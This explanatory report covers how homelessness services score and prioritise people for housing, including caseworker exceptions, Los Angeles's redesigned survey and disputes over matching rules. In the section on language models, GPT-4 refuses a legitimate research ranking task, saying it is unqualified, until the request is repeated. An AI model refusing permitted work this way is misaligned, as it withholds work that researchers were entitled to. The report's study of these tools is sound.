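An auditor could check these decisions only if staff wrote them down. The Los Angeles homelessness database records the housing each person is matched with, according to *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services*. An auditor could learn from such a record that someone in 35th place got a unit. To find out why, they would also need a record of everyone the matcher skipped, why the provider declined Joy, and who argued for Ruth.

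### Missing papers and choosy providers

Ivan's problem is real in Philadelphia. Pelle Tracey, a researcher and former social worker, interviewed 75 homeless people, workers and volunteers there and spent hundreds of hours at a soup kitchen and outreach centre between 2022 and 2024. In The Philadelphia Citizen's *Housing for the Homeless Shouldn't Be a Competition*, he reports that people who can't prove how long they have been homeless, or document a mental health diagnosis, may lose priority even if they are highly vulnerable. The city's database tracks shelter stays, but not all shelters take part. Leon, a 25-year-old who slept outside, could build up proof only by being in the right place when outreach workers came by. Requiring proof of need can therefore favour people who already have records in the system.

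Providers used to have much more say over whom they housed. Before coordinated entry, people in Philadelphia applied to each non-profit separately, and Tracey writes that providers are now less able to set places aside for clients they already work with. A city administrator told him the new arrangement was "immensely more supportive and fair". But Tracey thinks the city has automated too much, because staff match high scorers mechanically to whatever programme is open, even if it suits them badly. He would give staff and applicants more say in the match. That could produce better placements, but it would also make favouritism somewhat easier again.

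He also proposes letting applicants and frontline workers describe in their own words what the assessment missed, which carries less of this risk. Ruth could then make her own case without needing a caseworker willing to argue for her at a meeting.

In *After automation* (2024), Tracey and Patricia Garcia argue that the harm algorithms do in homelessness services calls for a reparative approach. Their other 2024 study, *Intermediation*, examines how frontline workers put prioritisation algorithms into practice. Soonavala and Tracey (2025) based a policy memo on it, titled *Algorithmic prioritization systems for homeless services must have human oversight*. Human oversight can mean that a caseworker corrects a score that looks wrong, or that a manager checks whether caseworkers are correcting scores only for people they like.

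### The patient the survey missed

Hazel Lopez, who directs coordinated entry at The People Concern, told The Markup about a homeless person in Los Angeles who was dying of cancer. The patient hadn't been homeless for long, and so might not have scored high on the VI-SPDAT. In such cases, Lopez said, non-profits go directly to LAHSA and explain that the assessment isn't capturing the person's situation. LAHSA then decides whether to grant the request. The article doesn't say whether the patient got a home.

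The short time without housing can't have been the main problem, since it would have lowered the patient's score by only one point. Even with points for illness, hospital visits and missed medication, a person with no other troubles would score well below the range for permanent supportive housing. The exception served the objective of preventing deaths, which carried little weight in the survey.

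In their 2024 review of algorithms in homelessness research, Moon and Guha warn that the most common type of model picks up average patterns and can misjudge people who don't fit them, which is a general argument for allowing exceptions. Their example is someone with a history of substance abuse whom a model rates as high-risk, but who is determined to live independently and may well manage it. An exception would lower this person's priority, and caseworkers have little reason to request that for a client. If staff correct only the scores that are too low, clients whose scores are too high keep places that someone else needs more.

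Los Angeles has since centralised some of this discretion. A few matchers in each of eight areas used to choose people for vacancies, using the score, the building's requirements and information from caseworkers. In July 2024 the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority took over matching for permanent supportive housing, to streamline the process and make it more transparent. The change should make it easier to collect data on who gets passed over, but it may also leave caseworkers with fewer people to whom they can explain an unusual case.

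### Why Allegheny County allows less discretion

In Allegheny County, strict eligibility rules limit how far coordinated entry workers can change someone's place on the list. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* contrasts this with bail decisions and the screening of child abuse reports, where people who see a risk score have much more discretion. In a study by Kawakami and colleagues, summarised in *Discretionary Trees* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2023), workers using the county's own child welfare tool drew on what they knew about a family to make up for the tool's limits. But pressure from their organisation sometimes led them to follow the tool against their own judgement.

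Part of the difference is that a worker who moves Ruth up the housing list moves somebody else down, while a judge can release one defendant without detaining another. Federal rules also require the CoC to follow its written priorities consistently, and many units come with conditions that no local worker can waive.

There seems to be a formal exception. In the county that Kuo and colleagues studied, whose tool matches the description of the AHA, workers may in rare cases file a "prioritization request" when they think neither the main score nor the survey score reflects how vulnerable a person is. Because workers have to file the request, the county should have a record to review.

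Staff have more influence over who stays reachable, and so who stays on the waitlist. They remove anyone from whom they can't get an update within 45 days of the last contact, unless the person is in a shelter or enrolled with a street outreach programme. Ruth would keep her place while she slept in a shelter. If she moved back to her car and her phone broke, she could lose it without anyone deciding that she needed housing less. The rule keeps providers from wasting time on people who have left or found a home, but it favours those who are easiest to find.

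Some people lose an offer because they are in hospital or in jail when it comes. The AHA prioritizes people likely to have a psychiatric stay or a jail booking, so the applicants it ranks highest are more likely than others to be unavailable. If nobody holds the unit for them, it goes to someone at lower risk, and the provider's need to fill a vacancy takes precedence over the county's objective.

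### What caseworkers did without a score

*The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services* describes how frontline staff in Toronto also use rules of thumb alongside the city's standard procedures to cope with uncertainty, a lack of resources, and clients who don't want to share information. *Discretionary Trees* tested how far such rules explain decisions, using St. Louis records from 2007 to 2014, before the city ranked people by score.

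The researchers trained decision trees, which sort households using a series of questions, and limited each tree to four questions in a row. One rule predicted transitional housing for households headed by a man who had an income of about $667 a month or less and who either had called the hotline before or was under 23. The trees correctly predicted the service for 9,481 of 12,546 households. The researchers treated the other 3,065 decisions, nearly a quarter, as caseworkers' discretion.

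The researchers looked most closely at two groups. Caseworkers gave transitional housing to 688 households for which the trees predicted an emergency shelter, and sent 749 to a shelter when the trees predicted transitional housing. Both groups scored as less vulnerable than random samples of households with the same prediction, on an imitation of the VI-SPDAT that the researchers built from the records. The 688 were also estimated to gain more from transitional housing than a random sample. Caseworkers had no access to these estimates, so they seem to have been good at identifying who would benefit.

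The caseworkers were less good at choosing which households to send to a shelter. Ideally, they would have chosen those that transitional housing would help least, but the 749 households they sent stood to gain about as much from it as a random sample. Pokharel and colleagues present this as a success because the caseworkers avoided an unusually large loss, but it could equally mean that the caseworkers had no particular skill at these decisions. The benefits are also a model's predictions, not measured results.

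A more complex model predicted caseworkers' decisions better than the short trees did, with an AUC of 94 percent versus 87 for transitional housing and 95 percent versus 76 for shelters. So even the decisions that looked like exceptions mostly followed patterns in the records. The researchers take this consistency as reassurance that caseworkers weren't acting arbitrarily, but a caseworker who always favoured the same kind of person would be just as predictable. The researchers' tests compared vulnerability and benefit, so they can't rule out favouritism by race.

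### Exceptions as a limited budget

If managers tolerate only a few exceptions, a caseworker has to decide when to use them. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) model this choice in *Budgeting Discretion*. In their model, the standing rule gives each unit to the neediest household, but the caseworker can override it for a household that would gain more. The caseworker should use an exception only if the gain from overriding the rule is larger than the value of keeping the exception for later.

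Suppose a caseworker has one exception left and two weeks to use it. Each week there is a 50 percent chance that an exception would help.

- If every useful exception saves 120 days of homelessness, keeping it for the second week is worth 60 days on average (0.5 × 120). The caseworker should use it at the first opportunity.
- If nine in ten useful exceptions save 50 days and one in ten saves 750, the average is still 120 days, and keeping the exception is still worth 60. The caseworker should now turn down a 50-day case in the first week and hope for a better one in the second.

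Doubling all the gains would change neither decision, and the researchers prove that this holds generally in their model. The decisions depend on how unequal the gains are, so a caseworker who expects an occasional emergency like the cancer patient's should save exceptions for it.

The odds that St. Louis caseworkers departed from the usual placement were 24 percent higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and 24 percent lower at weekends. Departures were also more common in October, when the federal fiscal year starts, than in most other months. This pattern would fit caseworkers who use up their exceptions early in the week or fiscal year, but the researchers acknowledge other explanations. For example, households that have waited all weekend may be in worse shape by Monday.

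Vacancies mattered too. When about four more households than usual had left transitional housing in the previous week, the odds that caseworkers would send someone to a shelter instead fell by 19 percent. The researchers argue that available space alone doesn't explain this, because they compared households with the same predicted placement. But the prediction is based on the household and doesn't account for which units were empty that week, so some of what both studies count as judgement may be a lack of beds.

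St. Louis later adopted the VI-SPDAT, but for many households the score still had little to do with who got housing. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) used assessments from 2021 to 2024 to test how well the score predicted who would receive rapid re-housing, transitional housing or permanent supportive housing. The AUC was 69 percent for single adults, 53 percent for families and 51 percent for young people. A family with a high score was hardly more likely to get housing than one with a low score. Eligibility and the supply of suitable units probably explain much of this.

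### Correction or favouritism?

An exception can correct an error in the score, reward someone for having a persistent caseworker, or do both. Suppose a county logs requests for exceptions for a year but can't grant any because it has no units, and then checks what happened to everyone who scored 6.

| Applicants who scored 6 | People | Came to harm within a year |
|---|---|---|
| White, caseworker asked for an exception | 40 | 12 (30%) |
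| White, nobody asked | 460 | 46 (10%) |
| Black, caseworker asked for an exception | 20 | 6 (30%) |
| Black, nobody asked | 480 | 72 (15%) |

The clients for whom caseworkers asked to set the score aside were two or three times as likely to come to harm as the others, so caseworkers clearly knew something that the score did not capture. But they asked half as often for Black clients, although more Black clients came to harm. Granting every request would have helped people in danger but also given white applicants an unfair advantage.

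When a county grants a caseworker's request to set the score aside, housing may prevent the harm that would have proved the caseworker right. Refused requests allow a partial test. If people whose requests were refused came to harm more often than others with the same score, their caseworkers were probably right about them. Officials presumably refuse the weakest cases, so this test would understate what caseworkers know. Comparing agencies would help detect favouritism. If two agencies have similar clients and one wins five times as many exceptions, its clients are benefiting from its connections or its persistence.

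Some published figures come close to an override rate by race. Allegheny County's staff must record why they use the Alt-AHA survey, so Cheng and colleagues could compare by race its use, the reasons for it and later enrolments. Counties could publish the same figures for prioritization requests, case conferences, declined referrals and removals from the list.

Records of who was passed over and why would be useful in Los Angeles, where a LAHSA committee found that Black clients received permanent supportive housing at equal or higher rates than other racial groups, despite scoring lower. Without such records, LAHSA can't tell whether exceptions or matchers' choices helped these clients, or which of these to protect when it changes the process.

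### Could a language model make the judgement?

A busy caseworker might ask a chatbot who should get housing first. *Street-Level AI* was mainly meant to test whether large language models, the technology behind chatbots, could make that judgment reliably.

In one experiment, eight language models chose which of two households would get a place in transitional housing and which would go to an emergency shelter. Each model judged ten pairs of households, ten times each. GPT-4 at first refused, on the grounds that it wasn't qualified, and the researchers repeated the request until it chose. When the models saw only predictions of who would become homeless again, GPT-3.5 favoured the household at higher risk and the other seven favoured the one at lower risk. When they saw only facts about the households, most gave the same answer each time for a given pair but followed no clear principle from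 one pair to the next. Members of the public had been similarly inconsistent in an earlier experiment by Kube, Das and colleagues.

For the second experiment, the researchers used real survey answers from 1,584 St. Louis households. To keep these confidential, they ran two small models on their own computers. Each model compared about 40 percent of all possible pairs, and the researchers combined its choices into a full ranking. Then they repeated the process. The table gives the correlation between each model's two rankings.

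| Group | Households | Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | DeepSeek (7 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 325 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Families | 698 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Young people | 561 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

Ruth could rank near the top of the list in one run and near the bottom in the next, even though her answers were the same. The choice of pairs probably explains little of this, since each single adult was compared with about 130 others in each run. The answers that best explained the rankings also changed between runs, and some of the most influential were blanks.

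The VI-SPDAT always gives the same score for the same answers, although people's answers often change between interviews. The models' rankings had almost no relationship to VI-SPDAT scores, and Llama's ran slightly in the opposite direction. Pokharel and colleagues conclude that the models fail to capture the principles behind existing systems. But the instructions were only to choose which household to prioritise for transitional housing, and didn't specify whether to favour the one in most danger or the one most likely to succeed. If a model ranked households by likely success, its rankings would differ from VI-SPDAT scores even if it worked perfectly. A difference in objective can't explain why the models' own rankings were inconsistent, though.

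Both models in the ranking test were small even for 2025, and far more capable ones have come out since, so these results are weak evidence of how consistent the best current models would be. A county that used one would still have to specify which households to favour. Otherwise the choice would depend on the model's defaults, and seven of the eight models in the first experiment tended to favour the households at lower risk, the reverse of what HUD asked for in 2016.

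## Who helps decide what a new tool should measure?

Homeless people and frontline staff sometimes help redesign scoring tools, but usually after others have decided most of what the tool is for. In the best-documented case, university researchers on the CESTTRR project in Los Angeles revised the VI-SPDAT from 2020 to 2023, consulting two local groups throughout. The groups changed the survey's questions a great deal, but there is little sign that they changed its target outcome.

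LAHSA and the funders had set the project's purpose before either group met. In 2018 a LAHSA committee on Black people experiencing homelessness asked for research into whether the survey served them worse, and another committee had similar concerns about how it served women. LAHSA, a research institute and a group of funders then advertised for a team to study the questions, the interviews and the scoring "with respect to race equity", according to CESTTRR. The goal was therefore a better score, which largely meant one that was fairer between races. Nobody asked the two groups whether Los Angeles should rank people by vulnerability at all, though HUD's rules would have limited their options.

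### An advisory board and a planning group

The first group was a Community Advisory Board. In August 2020 the researchers invited 57 people to apply, received 47 applications and chose 21 people. The board ended up with 20 members. About 73 percent had been homeless and 59 percent worked for homelessness services, so many had done both. About a third were Black. One member co-chaired the board with a researcher. The board's job was to identify problems with the survey, improve how staff conducted it and make its language more sensitive.

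The second group, the Core Planning Group, had about 15 members from LAHSA, two county health departments, United Way, the Hilton Foundation, the research institute and the committee on Black people experiencing homelessness. The group included the project's funders and the agency that would use the new tool. It vetted the research questions and the project's agenda, had the researchers start with the survey for single adults, and asked them to look into a cut-off score.

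Most of the people with direct experience of homelessness were therefore in the group that worked on language and interviews, while the people who paid for the tool and would run it were in the group that set the agenda. Both groups had a say in the target outcome.

### Five outcomes to choose from

On 2 June 2021 the researchers asked the advisory board what the tool should predict. They had drafted five possible answers, which they also took to the planning group.

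| Candidate | What would count | Problems the researchers listed |
|---|---|---|
| General vulnerability | A hospital visit, mental health crisis, jail booking, probation, addiction diagnosis or death | None |
| Long-term homelessness | Using homelessness services 180 days or more after the survey | Only roughly matches chronic homelessness, because records are incomplete |
| Street outreach | A new contact with an outreach programme | Misses other kinds of unstable housing |
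| Moving backwards | Returning to a shelter or the street after being housed, for example | Needs complicated rules |
| Death | A death in the coroner's or homelessness records | Misses many deaths, and those recorded were disproportionately of white people |

On the published evidence, the two groups approved one of five options that researchers had written for them, general vulnerability, so CESTTRR's report overstates their role when it calls this the "community-defined measure". The report doesn't describe what either group said about the options, whether anyone disagreed, or whether the discussion changed any of the options. The researchers did present strengths and weaknesses at the meetings, so members may have heard objections to general vulnerability that are missing from the published list.

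The choice of target mattered a great deal for people like the invented applicants Ruth and Dale. Dale has a jail booking and eight emergency visits, so he is clearly vulnerable in the general sense. Ruth has been to hospital only once but has had no stable home for 14 months, so she would score higher if the tool predicted long-term homelessness. Allegheny County added a version of that target to its own score in 2025.

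General vulnerability also had the drawback that the most common event dominates the score. A single visit to a county emergency room counts as much as a death. The same problem discouraged Allegheny County's designers from using a similar measure.

All five candidates came from government records, because the researchers couldn't test a survey against events that nobody had recorded. So the board couldn't choose to prevent unreported assaults, or illness that no county doctor had seen. The list also left out the benefit of housing.

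In earlier work by members of the same team on a survey for young people, communities chose a different outcome to prevent, namely homelessness lasting five years or more. CESTTRR's researchers therefore warn against assuming that the adult target suits young people or families.

### Nine questions were too few

The researchers then used the records to work out which of the survey's 35 items predicted general vulnerability, and how many points each should be worth. Their first version had only nine questions, and both groups objected that it was too short and left out important subjects. The researchers said it lacked *face validity*, meaning that it didn't look like a measure of vulnerability to the people who would have to use it.

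To find more questions, the researchers repeated their analysis 1,000 times, each time on a slightly different random sample of the records. They listed every question that earned points in at least one run. The list had 19 questions, and each got at least one point.

This is the clearest case of the two groups changing what the tool measures, though only within statistical limits. According to CESTTRR, the extra questions made no meaningful difference to overall accuracy or racial fairness. They could still make a large difference to individuals, because about ten of the 26 possible points come from questions that were not in the first version. (The maximum of 26 is based on the published point values; CESTTRR gives it as 24.)

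The groups' concern about appearances may have been reasonable, since a caseworker who thinks a survey ignores half of a client's problems is more likely to work around it. But the survey still left out several serious problems. It no longer asks directly whether someone has a mental illness or has been attacked since becoming homeless. If the 19 questions were the full list from the 1,000 runs, neither subject earned a point in any of them. CESTTRR doesn't explain the omission. The researchers' adjustment for racial fairness may be one reason, since white people have tended to report mental illness more often.

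The researchers made another change, partly for the sake of appearances. Their analysis had given 14 points for being held by police for more than 24 hours, when no other answer was worth more than three. They tried every value from 0 to 14 and chose 5, which kept accuracy and racial fairness within the limits they had set. The researchers, not the data, therefore determined the most important weight in the survey.

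Ruth's score on the two surveys shows what the redesign did to her case:

| Fact about Ruth | VI-SPDAT | Revised survey |
|---|---|---|
| Sleeps in her car | 1 | 1 |
| Has had no stable home for over a year | 1 | 3 |
| Has lived in her car twice in three years | 0 | 1 |
| Has been to an emergency room once in six months | 0 | 1 |
| Has unpaid parking fines | 1 | 0 |
| Owes her former landlord money | 1 | 1 |
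| Has lung disease and avoids doctors | 1 | 0 |
| Skips doses of her medicine | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **6** | **7** |

An interviewer might give Ruth an eighth point by counting her debts as legal trouble. Her lung disease and skipped doses together were worth two points on the old survey, but her illness now earns only the point for her hospital visit. The revised survey counts poor health only if it has made a person lose their housing or makes it hard to live independently, and Ruth manages on her own. If police had held her for 25 hours, she would have 12 points.

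Even that would leave her well short of 17, the score at which CESTTRR recommended flagging people for permanent supportive housing. Only about 5 percent of past applicants would have scored that high. To reach 17, someone who had been in police detention would need 12 of the other 21 points, compared with 17 for someone who hadn't.

### When new wording changes the measure

The advisory board had most influence over the wording. In the summer of 2021 its members held five 90-minute sessions to review the survey questions for adults, families and young people. They looked for questions that were unclear, unfair to some groups, or likely to upset people who had been through trauma. In November they rewrote the worst ones and voted online for their preferred versions. They then tested the winning versions in role-play, with members who worked for services interviewing members who had been homeless,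 and revised them until the board and the researchers agreed.

Many of the changes are improvements. The old survey included a question about whether anybody forced or tricked the person into doing things, and the new version limits it to the past year. Interviewers offer breaks and reassurance, and they ask whether the person would prefer an interviewer of their own race, gender or sexual orientation.

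Other changes altered what the questions measure. The old survey asked how many times a person had been homeless in three years. The board's version asked whether they had been homeless at least twice, and the final one asks whether they have been *unsheltered* at least twice, so someone who has been in and out of shelters no longer qualifies. The old question about medicine covered people who sold it or didn't take it as prescribed, while the new one covers only those who sell it to support themselves.

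The researchers calculated the points from answers to the old questions, so the points may not suit the new ones. A point that made sense for everyone who misused their medicine may be wrong for the smaller group who sell it. CESTTRR recommended checking the tool regularly, but nobody had tested whether answers to the new questions predicted harm as well as answers to the old ones did.

The clients the researchers interviewed in 2021 also wanted to know what the survey was for, what help was available and what would happen next. The new script answers only some of these questions. It says that the survey isn't a housing application and may help match people to resources, but it doesn't mention that their answers produce a score that affects their priority, or how little housing there is.

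### What 49 clients could test

In the summer of 2022, 18 case managers from nine agencies tried the new survey on two clients each. After seeing the results, the two groups asked for more clients who were Black, over 65 or transgender. The researchers added 13 people the following spring, for a total of 49.

The clients answered a satisfaction survey by phone. All of them felt they had been treated with dignity, 98 percent were comfortable with the process, and 90 percent thought the questions gave a good picture of their experience of homelessness. Of the 30 people who remembered taking the old survey, only about 55 percent preferred the new one.

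Even this modest preference may not be due to the questions. The case managers had just been trained, and they were interviewing their existing clients rather than strangers on their first day. The researchers also paid each client $60, and some case managers suggested paying everyone who takes the survey.

In interviews, 17 of the case managers described the new survey as shorter and clearer. It took about 20 minutes on average. They liked the scheduled breaks, though several wanted to put questions in their own words. Some clients still found the questions about self-harm, drugs and HIV difficult. The HIV question, which asks whether the person would be interested in housing for people with HIV or AIDS, also confused people. The board wrote a longer version of that question after the pilot, so the new wording was not tested in it.

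The pilot fairly tested whether people could tolerate the survey, but it couldn't test whether the survey identified the right people, because the researchers didn't keep the answers. The researchers asked case managers whether the survey gave a clear picture of a client's risks and needs, but didn't ask them which risks should count.

### From research project to official tool

Los Angeles took about two years to start using the new survey. In February 2024, LAHSA was still using the old survey and had announced no launch date for its replacement, according to The Markup's *L.A. Is Changing How It Scores Vulnerability of Unhoused People* (2024). A year later, Los Angeles County (2025) presented the 19-question survey under a new name, the Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT).

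Service providers switched to the tool at different times. Los Angeles County explained that LAHSA would train them during 2025 and that they would start using the tool once trained. A newsletter for caseworkers announced "LA HAT Live!" on 10 July 2025, as listed in Los Angeles County Homeless Services & Housing's *The Focus Release Archive*. At least some agencies were therefore using the tool by then, and training continued into 2026.

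The official description of the score already differs from what the researchers recommended. They insisted that the score shows who is vulnerable, not which kind of housing a person needs. Los Angeles County Homeless Services & Housing's flyer for training sessions in April 2026, *Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT) Training* (2026), advertises the score as a way to help connect people to "the right type of housing". The makers of the VI-SPDAT had complained of much the same misunderstanding.

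LAHSA planned to evaluate the tool with a partner, Arc4Justice, looking at how clients and interviewers experience the survey and whether it scores people of colour more equitably. It is unclear whether the evaluation has produced any results. Scores alone aren't enough to judge whether the tool is fair. The plan that Los Angeles County describes doesn't mention checking whether people with high scores later come to harm, which is what the tool is supposed to predict.

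Nithya Raman, who chaired the city council's housing and homelessness committee, told The Markup that she would withhold judgement until she saw data on how the changes affected who gets housed.

### What Allegheny County asked shelter residents

Allegheny County consulted homeless people more briefly. In January and February 2020, a few months before it launched the AHA, county staff held five focus groups with 29 people living in shelters, including young people, families and people who had been homeless for a long time. Each session was planned to last 90 minutes, and participants received a $15 gift card.

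The Allegheny County Department of Human Services published the guide that its staff followed. Staff described the old interview and the new score, then asked what might be better or worse about the change. They also asked people how they felt about the county using its records about them, and what they wanted to hear when they called for help. The guide includes no question about which harms the county should try to prevent.

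It was also written to persuade participants to support the new process. Staff were to close by telling them that the department expected the new process to be easier and less stressful, and that experts had been "very supportive so far". If the discussion needed prompting, staff could mention advantages and drawbacks of both methods, including that people might feel less in control under the new one.

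Overall, the residents preferred the new process. They disliked repeating painful stories to strangers, and some had seen older people give up in frustration during phone interviews. But they saw some fairness in asking everyone the same questions. They wanted to be able to check the county's records for mistakes, and a woman who had recently moved from another state pointed out that the county might have no records on her.

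One resident came close to challenging what the AHA was designed to predict. This person explained that people sometimes go to hospital for treatment and sometimes just for shelter, and that the records may not show which. Since frequent emergency visits were one of the three events the AHA predicted, this was a good reason to doubt that the score measured harm. The county treated it as a concern about missing detail and replied that workers would continue to use their own judgement, although in practice they have had little freedom to change a person's place on the list.

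The county answered other concerns more directly. It pointed to a website where people can look up their records and report errors, and to the Alt-AHA for people with little history in the county. It also wrote that all the analyses had found no discrimination by gender, among other things. But the Eticas audit had found five months earlier that the tool missed women more often than men.

None of these responses changed what the AHA predicted. The consultation may have made the process easier to accept, and residents' dislike of the old interview supported the county's decision to replace it. But their approval doesn't show that they agreed with the county about which harms matter most.

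### What people say when asked about the objective

People without technical training can comment on a tool's objective if somebody asks them. Kuo and colleagues (2023) used comic strips to take county workers, service providers and homeless people through each stage in the design of a tool that closely resembles the AHA, which prompted criticism of its purpose. If the tool was the AHA, people in the same county had opinions about its objective that nobody sought in the 2020 focus groups.

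*Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2024) reports on workshops with service providers and homeless people, in which researchers used "AI Failure Cards" to explain how a housing algorithm already in use had failed and to collect feedback. This is a sensible way to discuss an abstract system, but it depends on somebody deciding what counts as a failure. If a tool built to predict jail bookings gives Ruth a low score and she is never arrested, the tool has made no error by its own standard, though she might still consider the score a mistake.

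Officials get to discuss different things. For the same 2025 paper, researchers interviewed 13 people who shape housing policy in Los Angeles, some of whom had been homeless. In interviews of 60 to 75 minutes, participants described the faults of the current system, then commented on the queue-based model that Tang and colleagues had developed from the city's records. They generally welcomed the idea of such a tool, provided it was carefully designed and people still took part in the decisions, but they disagreed about what the design should be.

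The interviewers offered interviewees a choice between two definitions of racial fairness. One version of the model housed racial groups at equal rates, and the other aimed for equal rates of leaving homelessness for good. The two could lead to quite different decisions in Los Angeles. Black clients were getting at least their share of permanent supportive housing, so there was little to correct by the first standard. But LAHSA's committee had found that they returned to homelessness at much higher rates than others, which was a serious problem by the second.

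But the model's main objective was already set. Both versions followed the greatest-benefit principle rather than putting the people in most danger first. The researchers stressed that the model was only an example and that they weren't asking anyone to adopt it. Still, two of them, Eric Rice and Phebe Vayanos, had led parts of CESTTRR, and Vayanos supervised a student who had developed the model. The 13 participants had also been recruited through a contact at LAHSA. These connections could have made the participants more polite about the idea.

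Some officials may also want to tell clients less than clients want to know. The paper reports that staff deliberately withhold information about parts of the matching process from clients, to manage their expectations and stop them from gaming it. The model would let staff be more open, because a caseworker could tell Ruth her place in the queue and perhaps estimate her wait.

In their 2024 review of algorithms in homelessness research, Moon and Guha argue that researchers often treat predicting risk as if it settled who should be served. CESTTRR's researchers wrote that a community must decide what it values before it allocates housing, but they still recommended giving the highest scorers priority for permanent supportive housing. Their published list of advisory board meetings includes meetings on how to word questions, how to conduct interviews and what to predict, but none on whether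 the people at highest risk should get housing first.

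## Who can change the rule once it is in use?

In June 2023, while CESTTRR's researchers were finishing a new survey for Los Angeles, the region's coordinated entry system stopped ranking people by their scores. It kept the questions and weights behind the scores but adopted a new rule for filling vacancies, which gave the scores a smaller role. People who did not help design a score can often change who gets housed, because they write the matching rules, pay for the buildings or set the terms of federal grants.

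### From a ranking to a threshold

The new rule is in the Los Angeles Coordinated Entry System's *CES Permanent Supportive Housing Prioritization and Matching Guidance* (2023), which covers PSH in most of the county. One reason it gives for relying less on the survey is bias against Black people, which CESTTRR's research had confirmed. An adult now has to meet three conditions:

- enrolment in a programme that does outreach, provides temporary housing or helps people look for a home
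- a survey score of at least 8, or selection at a case conference
- a valid ID and proof of a Social Security number, both uploaded to the homelessness database

Staff then rank qualifying applicants by how long they have been homeless, how long they have been enrolled, or both. A case conference can also put someone forward. In this hypothetical example, Ruth and Dale compete with two other applicants, Omar and Nell, for one vacancy.

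| Applicant | Score | Months homeless | Months enrolled | Papers | Place by score | Place under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dale | 14 | 6 | 5 | Lost in jail | 1st | None until he replaces them |
| Omar | 12 | 20 | 18 | Uploaded | 2nd | 2nd by time homeless, 1st by time enrolled |
| Nell | 9 | 60 | 2 | Uploaded | 3rd | 1st by time homeless, 2nd by time enrolled |
| Ruth | 6 | 14 | 3 | Uploaded | 4th | None, unless a case conference selects her |

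Nell gains because she has been homeless for five years, and her low score doesn't count against her once it passes 8. Dale loses although he has the most problems. The guidance doesn't say when staff should go by time homeless and when by time enrolled, so whoever picks the measure decides whether Nell or Omar comes first.

The change should help Black applicants who score above 8 but lower than white applicants. It does not help those whom the survey wrongly scores at 7, although the evidence of bias applies to them too.

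Having documents ready used to be a preference but is now a requirement, which staff can waive only if the housing doesn't call for documents or if they can't find anyone else in the county who has them. In a county with tens of thousands of homeless people, the second waiver will rarely help anyone. The requirement lets staff fill a flat faster, but it probably excludes many of the people with the most severe needs, since someone in psychosis or just out of jail is less likely to have kept an ID card.

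The enrolment condition has a similar effect. Someone who sleeps in a car and has never met an outreach worker can't be on the list. The system introduced the condition because staff struggled to find the right contact person for each applicant in the database, and programme staff can reach their own clients more easily.

New buildings add another step. If a building has 50 units, staff notify 100 people who meet its criteria and tell them to apply immediately. The property then processes applications in the order it receives them. Years of homelessness may put Nell among those 100, but if everyone qualifies, the first 50 to apply get the homes and the rest join the building's waitlist. This brings back some of the first-come, first-served allocation that HUD objected to in 2016, and it favours people with a working phone and an attentive caseworker.

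### The city makes its own exception

In August 2023, weeks after the matching rule was finalized, the city of Los Angeles told developers of city-funded permanent supportive housing that they could use "alternative matching" instead of the rule for up to 75 percent of the units in a building, according to KCRW's *Karen Bass introduces new system for homeless housing*. Alternative matching gave priority to people in shelters who met the basic income and disability requirements.

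Mercedes Marquez, then Mayor Karen Bass's chief of housing and homelessness, argued that the old approach kept apartments empty for two to four months while staff searched for one person at a time. That is a serious loss, since leaving 50 apartments empty for three months wastes about as much housing as leaving 12 empty for a year. She also wanted people in encampments to see that accepting a shelter bed could lead to a permanent home, and each person who moved on would free a bed.

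Los Angeles had 16,521 shelter beds for 46,260 homeless people, enough for at most 36 percent of them at any one time. Shayla Myers of the Legal Aid Foundation of Los Angeles objected that the city handed out shelter beds politically, often to clear encampments that drew complaints. If she was right, a neighbour's complaint could get someone a shelter bed and later a permanent home, while a sicker person on a quieter street got neither. City councilmember Bob Blumenfield said he had "fought tooth and nail" to secure about two dozen of the 89 units in one building for people from nearby shelters. He argued that reserving units this way helps persuade residents to accept such buildings.

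In an undated statement from her office, Mayor Karen Bass called coordinated entry "dysfunctional, impractical and inequitable" and welcomed a unanimous City Council vote to reform it. She too complained mainly about empty units. The goal of filling units quickly conflicts with the goal of finding the people in most danger whenever those people are hard to find.

The city was still unsure how much freedom it had to change the rule. The Los Angeles City Council's *Housing and Homelessness Committee Report* (2025) records that on 3 December 2025 a council committee approved a request for several reports and sent it to the full council. The committee wanted to know whether HUD's rules required the region's way of ranking people by the severity of their needs, how other areas satisfied HUD, and whether a recent cut in the score threshold had filled units faster.

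HUD's 2017 notice leaves it to CoCs to define severe need, so Los Angeles has never had to rank people by a survey score. HUD had also withdrawn its more detailed 2016 guidance 12 days before the committee met.

The committee also asked about time-limited subsidies, which work much like RRH. It wanted to know whether these programmes could skip the standard matching process and immediately house people who had recently become homeless, had their papers ready and didn't need intensive services. That would favour someone like Lena, the invented 24-year-old who has just lost her job, over Ruth and Dale.

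### Who fills the homes that the city pays for?

By then LAHSA, the agency that ran the matching, was losing its funders. Los Angeles County provided about $348 million of LAHSA's $875 million budget, and in April 2025 it decided to move most of that money to a new county department (Los Angeles Times, 2025). County Supervisor Lindsey Horvath argued that combining programmes would improve oversight. HUD later suspended LAHSA's access to federal money, alleging fraud and misuse of funds, and LAHSA sued.

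The CoC therefore needed another organisation to apply for federal grants, carry out the annual count, and manage the database and coordinated entry. Its board proposed that the county do this. City leaders protested on 9 October 2026, after a meeting to vote on the plan broke down within two minutes. In Newsroom America's *LA Leaders Blast Homelessness Board Meeting Breakdown as Angelenos 'Silenced'* (2026), they complain that the city pays for most of the housing while the county decides who lives in it, including people from other cities.

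Four days later the CoC's members voted 310 to 9 to give the county responsibility for the grant application and the count. The CoC's co-chair, Ben Kay, said that people affiliated with the county could not vote, according to MyNewsLA's *LA Considers Litigation as Officials Seek More Control on Homeless Response* (2026). The City Council responded by asking its lawyers to prepare options for a lawsuit and its staff to look again at setting up a separate CoC for the city.

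Councilmember Ysabel Jurado, who chairs the council's homelessness committee, later said that the city had been willing to concede the application and the count. In MyNewsLA's *LA Homeless Entity to Settle Data Battle Between City, County* (2026), she says the real issue was "the matching program and the data". On 26 October, after the city and county reached a data-sharing agreement, the CoC's members gave the county the database and coordinated entry as well. City officials came to support the decision.

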